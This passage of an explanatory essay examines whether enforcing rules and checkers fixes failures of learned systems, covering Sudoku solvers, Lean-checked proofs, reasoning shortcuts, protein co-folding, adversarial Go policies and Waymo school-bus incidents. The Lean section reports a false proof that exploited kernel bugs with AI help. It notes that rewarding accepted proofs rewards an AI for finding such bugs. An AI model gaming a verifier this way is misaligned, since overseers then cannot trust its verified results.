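The same design may already have worked outside its training data on mazes. Etcheverry and colleagues trained a version on mazes of 9 by 9 cells and tested it on 1,000 mazes of 201 by 201, about 500 times the area. It solved each one in a single run. Other researchers had published the benchmark years earlier. However, walls in this version block the signals between cells, which builds part of the rule into the network. Finding a path through a maze is also a much easier kind of problem than Sudoku.

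Two other systems solve more than 99% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles. One, reported in *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026), is a network that repeats its calculation until the result stops changing, with no external checker. The other, reported in *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026), is a network trained on 1,000 solved puzzles. It solved 99.99% of 422,786 new puzzles within its time limit and the rest with longer runs. Neither result meets the terms, because Sudoku-Extreme tests difficulty, not a planned change from the training puzzles.

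He and Wu's network is also a borderline case by design, because its structure enforces whatever rules it learns. It learns which combinations never occur, and a force inside it keeps growing for as long as its current answer contains one of them. In a separate experiment, it learned 98.6% of the 7,290 prohibitions that make up the rules of Sudoku (nine digits for each of the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or block). This is direct evidence that a network can extract the rules from examples.

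Changing the size of the grid is a harsher test. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a network trained on 9-by-9 puzzles that solved 95.46% of the 4-by-4 puzzles but none of the 16-by-16 or 25-by-25 ones. It still filled in about half of the empty cells correctly on the 16-by-16 grids, far more than chance, so some of what it had learned carried over.

Language models fail the refutation test, judging by the available figures. Kong and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 33% of a set of 100 Sudoku variants that call for creative reasoning. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), every large reasoning model tested scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may understate what current models can do. A model that writes and runs a solver would do well, but the test excludes that. Kong and colleagues accept such tool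 use in principle, but they want the check to be compulsory because models sometimes skip the tool, give it the wrong problem or ignore its result.

A network that broke the rules in 0.5% of cases would pass the test and refute the thesis as Kong and colleagues define it. That would not settle the argument, because a user still would not know which answers broke the rules. A checker would identify them in less than a microsecond per answer.

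### Delivery routes

Delivery planning is closer to industrial use. In one standard problem, a vehicle must take the shortest route that visits 100 customers, each within a set time window, and returns to the start. Finding such a route is hard because 100 stops can be put in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, but checking whether a route is on time requires only adding up the travel times and comparing each arrival with the customer's window.

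Kong and colleagues report that early neural planners produced routes that missed at least one period in 38.22% of cases. A 2024 method reduced this to 6.96%, and a 2026 method reduced it to 0.03% within ten rounds of refinement. These figures come from different systems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from checking rather than better networks.

The remaining 0.03% of routes are invalid, so this system does not guarantee that every route it returns is valid. To guarantee that, it would have to pass those cases to a solver, which might take a long time, or report that it had no valid route. A valid route may still be needlessly long, because the check covers only arrival times.

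### Checking every word against a grammar

A checker can also act while the network is still producing its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of any token that would break a given grammar, such as the format of a data file, to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. Every finished output then has the right form, so other software can read it. The method needs no retraining.

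Blocking tokens one at a time can distort the answer. Suppose a form accepts only "safe" or "not safe", and someone asks a model whether a bridge is safe. The model gives "not" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and "safe" 0.1. After "not", it gives "sure" a probability of 0.99 and "safe" 0.01. Without blocking, the model would write "not sure" 89.1% of the time, "safe" 10% and "not safe" 0.9%.

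The grammar permits "not" as a first word but forbids "sure" after it, so the model has to continue with "safe". It now writes "not safe" 90% of the time, although without the grammar it assigned "safe" about 11 times the probability of "not safe". Generating whole answers and discarding the invalid ones would preserve that ratio, but it would waste about nine attempts in ten. Letting the form accept "not sure" is a better solution here.

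Blocking also works only if every partial output the checker permits can be completed without breaking the rules. For data formats, a program can usually use the grammar to ensure this, unless the output reaches a length limit first. In Sudoku, a program can easily block any digit that already appears in the same row, column or box, but the model may still reach a cell for which no digit is left. To avoid such dead ends in advance, the program would have to solve the puzzle.

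### Action filters

Some errors are too serious to allow even during reinforcement learning. An action filter, also called a shield, checks each action the program proposes and replaces it if it could lead to breaking a rule. The filter can prevent mistakes from the first attempt, whereas a penalty in the loss works only after the program has made some. Chess and Go programs use the simplest kind of filter, a list of legal moves.

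For machines that move, the filter has to look ahead. Consider a warehouse robot that travels at 6 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v²/(2b) = 36/6 = 6 metres.

The filter lets the robot continue for another half second only if it will still have enough room to stop. The first half second would leave 7 metres, which is enough, so the filter allows it. Another half second would leave 4 metres, which is too little, so the filter brakes, and the robot stops 1 metre from the wall.

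The guarantee holds only if the robot can brake at least as hard as the filter assumes. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 9 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 2.8 metres per second. If the designers assume a wet floor from the start, the filter brakes at once, and on a dry floor the robot stops 4 metres short of the wall. A cautious filter therefore blocks useful actions. A program trained behind a filter may also never learn to avoid what the filter blocked, which would make removing the filter later dangerous.

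### Proofs checked in Lean

Checkers have been most successful in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. This check is mechanical, even for a proof that took years to find. Lean's rules define what counts as a proof but not how to find one, so the bitter lesson does not apply to rules of this kind.

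The system has no fallback solver, because no program can prove every true statement. When the network fails, the system returns no proof, but any proof it does return is valid if the kernel is sound.

Kong and colleagues compare two systems on a standard set of problems. One solved about 53% with a single attempt at each. The other solved 95.08% by searching for a proof one step at a time, with Lean checking each one. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a similar system from the company Axiom, which has proved open research problems in about 24 hours.

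In September 2026, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can predict an infinite speed. Lean has certified the proof, which, according to Scientific American, all but guarantees that it is correct. OpenAI needed 17 hours to translate the 166-page paper into Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. This assumes 40 hours for a page of an undergraduate textbook, multiplied by a guessed factor of 20 because research papers are denser.

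Checking a proof by computer can take substantial computing resources. Anthropic's Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check it on an ordinary machine, which ran out of memory, and a successful one on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can also contain errors. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and that it exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug could have let through a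 proof of any statement.

A second, independent checker had a different bug instead, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both bugs. Such bugs matter more when an AI system writes the proofs, because rewarding the system for every accepted proof also rewards it for finding them. Anyone can protect against this by running old proofs through a repaired checker.

### The 722 manuscripts

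On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

Lean had not checked any of the three withdrawn manuscripts. According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but these three did not. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% had a complete Lean proof and that 14 other manuscripts needed repairs.

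The withdrawals are very weak evidence that the checked manuscripts are more reliable. All three go back to one error, and if errors were equally common in both groups, a single error would still fall in the unchecked group 55% of the time. The reason to trust the checked proofs is that a sound kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

That trust extends only to what the Lean code states. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more.

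Something similar happened in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six manuscripts go beyond the Lean proof and include a result that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

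### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker can't test whether the theorem in the code is the one its author meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. In Lean, the obvious way to write this uses a type of number that includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

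This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

*Paper2Lean* (2026) measured how often such mismatches occur when an AI system translates papers into Lean. Four experts compared 494 translated items from 20 papers with the originals. Lean had accepted every item, but 21 of them (about 4%) differed in meaning from the originals.

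People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed them, and AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. The models also found seven published theorems that were false as written, mostly because they left out a trivial assumption. Another collection, with 3,604 statements, has had 511 corrections.

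OpenAI's collection has some known mismatches. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) mentions a manuscript about two-dimensional objects whose Lean version omits the requirement that they be two-dimensional, which OpenAI's notes acknowledge. Omitting this requirement strengthens a theorem about all two-dimensional objects but weakens a theorem that such an object exists. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a preprint which argues that parts of the Navier–Stokes proof don't match their Lean versions. The preprint treats the correctness of the original proof as a separate question.

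Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but not always. Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November 2026 Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is the proof itself, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

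## Rules satisfied for the wrong reasons

A Lean proof can be valid even though its formal statement differs from what its author meant. Similarly, a learned system can give a wrong answer even when every output obeys a correct rule. Such failures are the hardest test of the claim that stating a rule removes the fault, because a missing or broken rule can't explain them.

### Two digits that add up to 3

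Suppose a network reads two pictures of handwritten digits, and a program adds the two readings. During training, the pictures always show a 1 and a 2, in either order. The individual digits are not labeled, and the only rule is that the sum must be 3. The network can satisfy this rule by reading both digits correctly, or by reading every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, since the sum is still 3. If a network that has learned the swapped readings is then given two 1s, it reads both as 2s, and the program correctly adds those readings and returns 4.

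*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses this swap to introduce reasoning shortcuts, in which a neuro-symbolic system misreads its inputs but still satisfies its rules. Unlike an ordinary shortcut, which replaces the rule, a reasoning shortcut keeps the rule but gives its terms the wrong meaning. The examples don't determine what "1" and "2" mean, much as they didn't determine the rule itself in earlier cases.

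Training can't detect the swap because the loss depends only on the sum. DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, calculates the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the readings that lead to it. A network can give "1, 2" a probability of 1, give "2, 1" a probability of 1, or give each a probability of one half. In all three cases, the sum 3 has a probability of 1 and the loss is zero.

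*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a more dangerous example. A car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes the car stop every time it should. But if the same network were reused in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive at pedestrians because the network classifies them as red lights.

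### Counting the readings that fit

Write g for the true contents of an input, α(g) for the network's reading of them, and β for the program that applies the rule. A reading fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The correct reading always fits, but other readings can fit too. These are reasoning shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues count them. The number depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the readings the network can learn and what the loss rewards, so a remedy could target any of these.

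Takemura and colleagues work through a small case with pictures of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. In training, the system is given that the 0 and the 3 add up to 3, and so do the 1 and the 2. If each kind of picture must get a different digit, eight readings fit these sums, and seven of them are shortcuts. There are eight because the values 0 and 3 can go to either pair of pictures, and each pair can then take its values in either order (2 × 2 × 2).

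These shortcuts come from symmetries, which are rearrangements of the digits that turn every valid reading into another valid one. Exchanging 1 and 2 is a symmetry here. Takemura and colleagues proved that if only the correct reading fits, no exchange of two digits can turn it into another valid reading. However, the absence of such exchanges doesn't guarantee that only the correct reading fits. Suppose the second picture must show one more than the first, and the third one more than the second, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit. Exchanging any two digits breaks the rule, but replacing each digit with the next one in the count gives another valid reading.

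Checking for symmetries isn't enough either, because a rearrangement may turn one valid reading into another even if it doesn't do so for every valid reading. The reliable test is to search for a second reading that fits. The search can take very long in the worst case, but it took about half a second or less in each of the eight domains that Takemura and colleagues tested.

### Which examples settle the meaning

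More examples can remove shortcuts if they contain the right combinations. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, start with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, rules out every shortcut. The first forces the network to read the 5 correctly, so the 4 must be 9 − 5, the 3 must be 8 − 5 and the 2 must be 5 − 3.

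Other rules allow shortcuts no matter how many examples there are. Suppose a network reads two pictures of binary digits, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the right answer for all four combinations. The same swap would give wrong answers in addition, because two 0s and two 1s have different sums, but under the matching rule both pairs give 0.

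According to a theorem reported in the 2026 survey, this difference determines whether a network that reads each picture separately can learn the digits from the answers alone. If repeated digits always give different answers, the error rate for single digits falls with the error rate for answers, but only in proportion to its k-th root, where k is the number of pictures. For two pictures and a 1% error rate for sums, the square root is 10%, so a system's sums can be accurate while its digit readings are noticeably worse.

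The theorem assumes that the network reads each digit separately. When Marconato and colleagues (2023) let a network read both digits together, 83–100% of the trained models learned shortcuts, depending on the system, even though the training set contained every combination of digits. A network that sees both pictures can misread 1 and 4 as 2 and 3 and still get the right sum. No model learned a shortcut when the network had to read each picture separately.

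### Remedies and their results

Reading digits separately was not enough to identify them correctly when training left out many combinations. In another experiment by Marconato and colleagues, training included 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. All three systems read the digits separately, but they got almost every digit wrong. Their F1 scores, averaged over the possible answers, were below 1% on the digits but between 85% and 99% on the sums, with two of the systems nearly perfect on the sums.

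Training on more varied rules helped a great deal in a related task. Systems trained only to add scored about 0% on the digits and those trained only to multiply scored 38–78%, while systems trained to do both scored 98–99.8%. The 2026 survey illustrates this with two pairs of digits, 4 and 5 (sum 9, product 20) and 3 and 2. It overstates the result in saying that only the correct reading then remains, because exchanging the 4 and the 5 changes neither the sum nor the product. A third example is still needed to show which is which.

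A few labels can rule out the wrong readings. In the case with eight valid readings, telling the network which picture is the 1 also determines the 2, which leaves two readings. Identifying the 0 as well leaves only the correct one. But labels for some digits don't always help the network identify the others. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) labelled every 4 and 9 in the task with even and odd pairs, and DeepProbLog still scored 1% on the digits.

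They had more success with prototypes. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the prototype for a digit is the average of the lists for its labelled examples. The closer a new picture's list is to a prototype, the more probable that digit becomes. Training then has to satisfy the rule and keep similar pictures together. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores, in per cent, for identifying what the pictures show. The middle column is for an ordinary network trained first on the labelled pictures, which included more than 150 altered copies in the first two tasks.

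| Task | No labels | Labels, ordinary network | Labels, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Shapes and colours | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Driving scenes | 8 | 5 | 16 |

The first two tasks used one labelled picture for each digit, shape or colour. For shapes and colours, most of the improvement came from the labels, since the ordinary network did nearly as well. Every category also needed its own labelled example. The prototype score fell from 94% to 65% with one category unlabelled, and to 42% with two.

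For driving scenes, even 126 labelled pictures helped little, and the scores varied so much between runs that the rise from 8% to 16% may be partly luck. Marconato and colleagues (2023) got better results on the same collection with far more labels, although their baseline was also much higher. Labels raised their score on 21 facts about each scene, such as whether the road was clear, from 39% to 60%, while the score on the car's actions fell from 71% to 68%. A network that learned the facts from labels alone also reached 60%, so the driving rules added almost nothing to accuracy on these facts.

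Takemura and colleagues' attempts at repair support the same conclusion. Their program removed shortcuts by fixing one reading at a time. It had to fix only one or two readings for the digit tasks, but all 21 for one driving task, and it failed completely on a second driving task. They used only a handful of artificial scenes for the driving tasks, and a full training set would rule out more readings. Still, rules such as "stop if there is an obstacle" give little information about what an obstacle looks like.

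In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) found that the way designers connect the rules to the network also strongly affects whether shortcuts arise.

Designers who can't remove the shortcuts may be able to detect them. The 2026 survey describes a method called bears, which trains five to ten networks and rewards them for reading the inputs differently while still giving the right answers. In the car example, one network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, but they would agree about green lights. Their disagreement shows which readings the rule leaves open, and people can then label those first. A single network usually gives no such warning because it tends to assign high confidence even to its wrong readings.

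### Drug molecules in altered binding sites

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Models such as AlphaFold 3 take the protein's sequence of amino acids and the drug's chemical formula, and predict where every atom will be when the two are bound. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the drug's atoms are on average within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, a little more than the length of a chemical bond.

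Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested whether co-folding models respond to the forces that hold a drug in place (*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, 2025). In one test, they took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the amino acids around the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of the contacts with ATP. In another version they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still tended to place ATP in the original site, sometimes with overlapping atoms. The University of Basel, where the researchers work, reports that in tests on hundreds of proteins, the models' predictions failed to reflect such changes more than half the time.

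One weakness of the test is that these models can't predict that a drug doesn't bind, because they learn from structures of bound molecules and must put the drug somewhere. Some contacts with the protein's backbone also survive the change to glycine. But when the pocket was blocked, the models should at least have put the drug elsewhere, and often they didn't.

Tests on new structures suggest that the models rely heavily on similar training examples. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,600 structures published after the models' training cutoff and sorted them by how closely the pocket and the drug's position in it resembled a training example. Accuracy was high for close matches and fell steeply as similarity decreased.

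In one standard test, AlphaFold 3 gave 4.4% of the molecules the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. A later version of Boltz-1, an open model of the same kind, uses penalties, called physical potentials, for errors such as overlapping atoms, impossible bond lengths and wrong handedness. The model starts with randomly placed atoms and moves them into position over many steps, and at each step the penalties push the atoms towards a physically possible arrangement. The penalties removed nearly all the physical errors but hardly changed how often the model put the drug in the right place.

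The potentials had little effect on accuracy because a molecule can have perfect bonds and touch nothing it shouldn't while sitting in the wrong pocket. Whether it binds depends on a difference in free energy,

ΔG = G(bound) − G(protein alone) − G(drug alone),

where a lower value means stronger binding. The penalties don't calculate this difference, and it is hard to calculate well. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, much less than the energy of a single chemical bond, changes the predicted strength of binding tenfold. The physical rules that are easy to enforce exclude impossible answers, but many possible answers remain, and most of them are wrong.

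### Go programs that lose to amateurish play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, is programmed with the exact rules and never makes an illegal move. It also searches ahead, and it plays far better than the best humans.

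Search can't reach the end of most games, so a neural network estimates the chance of winning from the positions where it stops. The program then averages these estimates:

V = (1/N) · Σ v(position).

If the network gives a doomed position and every position that follows from it a 99% chance of winning, the average is also 99%, whether the search averages a hundred evaluations or a million. The mistake shows up only when the search goes far enough ahead to reach the capture of the stones.

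Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. Its first successful method exploited the scoring by leaving scattered stones in KataGo's territory. Human players would agree to remove these stones as dead, but the computer rules in use counted them. KataGo passed as if its territory were secure, and lost. Some Go players dismissed this as a technicality, although KataGo had trained under these rules.

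The second method won games without any dispute about scoring. The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late, and lost a huge group. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human amateurs could beat the attacker easily, so it had not become a strong player. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

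KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network counts liberties by passing information along connected stones, and that it may count the same liberties more than once when the stones form a ring. The network's inputs already mark groups with one, two or three liberties, but by the time a ring had few enough liberties to be marked, it was usually too late to save the stones.

Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had trained a version on hand-made positions with rings. The researchers trained another version against a series of new attackers, and built a third program around a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The first two defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first program, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly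 with new variations on the ring. The researchers concluded that training had covered too few kinds of attack.

These failures show that a system with perfect rules and a deep search can still make a large and confident error. The win rates don't measure how often KataGo misjudges ordinary games, because the failures required a determined opponent and large rings are rare in ordinary play.

### What the rule has to cover

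In Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won at the end. During the game, the program relies on a learned estimate that the rules don't restrict. Similarly, the physical potentials restrict the shape of a molecule but not the choice of pocket. A designer who adds a rule to prevent failures should therefore check whether it limits the learned quantity that decides the outcome. If it doesn't, enforcing the rule more strictly won't help.

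Something other than the rule must also connect its terms to the world. For the digits, a labelled picture of a 1 did this, and so did a pair of 5s with the sum 10. For a car, it would mean checking the reports of pedestrians against scenes that people have labelled, including scenes with both a pedestrian and a green light. Checking only whether the car stopped would not reveal the mistake.

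## Traffic law and self-driving cars

Traffic rules have exceptions, and a car can follow the rules only if it correctly recognises what is around it. Driving is also a good test of the fourth premise, that a system in use receives unfamiliar inputs and gives no warning when it does, because a car's own movements determine what its cameras record next.

### How small errors accumulate

Many self-driving systems learn by imitation. Developers record what human drivers did in each situation and train a network to do the same. Suppose the network makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 (ε = 0.001) and a drive takes T = 100 steps. If mistakes did not make later ones more likely, the expected number would be Tε = 0.1 per drive.

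But a mistake moves the car, perhaps 30 centimetres towards the kerb. Good drivers are rarely there, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do next, and another mistake becomes more likely. In the worst case, the network gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2,

or about 5. Researchers usually quote the simpler bound T²ε, which is 10 here. Under either formula, a drive twice as long has about four times as many mistakes.

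If the network could return to its course within five steps, the total would be only about 0.5. Examples of recovery can therefore help more than additional examples of good driving. Similarly, the network that gave taxi directions in Manhattan handled detours much better when trained on random walks than when trained on shortest routes.

An open-loop test compares the network's choices with a human driver's on a recorded drive. It doesn't reveal the problem, because the recording returns the car to the human's path at every step. In a closed-loop test, the network controls a simulated car and has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

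### ChauffeurNet

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network to imitate human drivers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. They had up to 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. They made the task easier by giving the network a picture from above, in which other software had already drawn the lanes, traffic lights and road users. The network had to plan the car's path for the next two seconds.

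The picture given to the network included the car's recent path. Human drivers slow down before they reach a stop sign, so a network trained on their driving can learn to use the slowing, rather than the sign, as its cue to stop. When that network drives by itself, it never starts to slow, so it never stops. The researchers prevented this by hiding the recent path in half of the training examples.

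In simulation, the network trained only by imitation still got stuck behind cars parked on narrow streets, or hit them. The researchers altered some recorded drives so that the car was up to half a metre off course in each direction and had to steer back. They also added penalties to the loss for hitting other road users and for leaving the road. These penalties needed the altered drives because the original recordings contained no collisions, while some of the altered ones did.

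They tested each version on 20 variations of the parked-car scene. Versions trained with the altered drives and the penalties still hit the parked car about half the time if they were also trained to imitate every example. The final version, trained without the imitation loss on a random half of the examples, hit it in 10% of the tests. That version also recovered in all 20 tests that started it off course, while pure imitation recovered in none. But pure imitation had the smaller error in the open-loop test.

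All the versions stopped for red lights and stop signs in simple tests, so imitation was enough for ordinary cases of those rules. The final version also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues wrote that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. It was no longer purely data-driven, because its penalties expressed rules against collisions and leaving the road. Planners that learn only by imitation still often follow safety constraints poorly in closed-loop tests, according to *RAD-LAD* (2026).

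### A simple formula against learned planners

nuPlan is a driving simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used it to compare planners, the part of a self-driving system that decides where to go and how fast. Their closed-loop test had 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each, with scores from 0 to 100. A collision that was the car's fault usually reduced the score for that scene to zero.

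The simplest rule-based planner, the Intelligent Driver Model, was more than twenty years old. It follows the middle of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to

a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²),

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it should keep. The acceleration limit a and the exponent δ are fixed numbers. On an empty road, the last term is close to zero and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to s*, the last term equals 1 and the car slows down.

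This formula scored 77, ahead of the best learned planner at 72. Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, which uses the formula to generate 15 paths with different speeds and positions in the lane. It simulates each path, chooses the best and brakes if it predicts a collision within two seconds. PDM-Closed scored 92. A small learned planner had the best open-loop score, 86, but scored 54 in the closed loop, where its errors could accumulate until the car left the road.

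The comparison tested decisions, not perception, because every planner received a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. PDM-Closed also chose its paths with a formula very similar to the benchmark's own scoring. The simulated traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and nuPlan's developers acknowledge in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that this may have given planners based on the same model an unfair advantage.

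*nuPlan-R* (2025) tested this by replacing the traffic with cars controlled by a network trained on recordings. The table gives the closed-loop scores. The last row shows the result of replaying the human driver's original actions.

| Planner | Random scenes, formula traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, formula traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
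| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Human replay | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

With the learned traffic, the learned planner did better on hard scenes, but the rule-based planner still did slightly better on random ones. The human drivers' much higher scores suggest that the learned traffic is more realistic. But it may favour learned planners, because both imitate the same kind of recordings.

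A learned planner, GIGAFLOW, has since outscored PDM-Closed even with the original traffic, by 93.8 to 92.1 according to *Mosaic* (2026). GIGAFLOW trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator full of other learning cars and used none of nuPlan's recordings. It could therefore learn from the results of its own mistakes, which imitation doesn't allow. Like the language models trained with automatic checkers, it didn't learn from examples alone.

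### Planning with imperfect perception

In a real car, the planner has to rely on what the cameras and other sensors detect. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested planners under this condition using UniAD, a learned system that turns camera images into a driving path. Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds other cars.

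Nine of the textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's learned planner, and seven scored lower. The best one, which searches for a path around stationary obstacles and then calculates the steering and speed, scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for the learned planner. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, while the learned planner hit one in 31. However, a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes.

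The textbook planner had no advantage when another car steered towards it, because UniAD did not predict the turn. Look also used the comparison to find which part of UniAD caused its crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner must have been at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be either UniAD's perception or its planner.

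These scores measure collision avoidance more than obedience to traffic law. HUGSIM doesn't penalise a car for using the oncoming lane, for example.

### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that displays its stop signals. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car went around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

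Waymo recalled the software in December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the cars had stopped or slowed for a school bus, then set off again before its lights stopped flashing or its stop arm folded in. The software included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as school buses. A new release, widely installed in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated the car as being in a bus's way and needing to move.

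Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way.

The recall report identifies two functions that failed: predicting other road users' behaviour, and choosing between stopping for a school bus and keeping out of its way. Both priorities are sensible, but the software treated keeping out of the bus's way as an exception to stopping for it. The report doesn't say whether a neural network or hand-written code performed either function, so the case doesn't show that a learned component failed to follow a rule. The case also doesn't fit the fourth premise well, because the cars had encountered school buses before and the behaviour appeared after a change in the software, not in road conditions.

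### Incidents after the fix

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account of a later incident in Austin in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus. There were no collisions.

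This incident doesn't meet the definition of a brittle failure, because the system requested human help before it broke the law. The person whose job was to resolve the uncertainty made the mistake. A hand-written rule to stop for active signals would not have helped if the software accepted that person's wrong answer about whether the signals were active.

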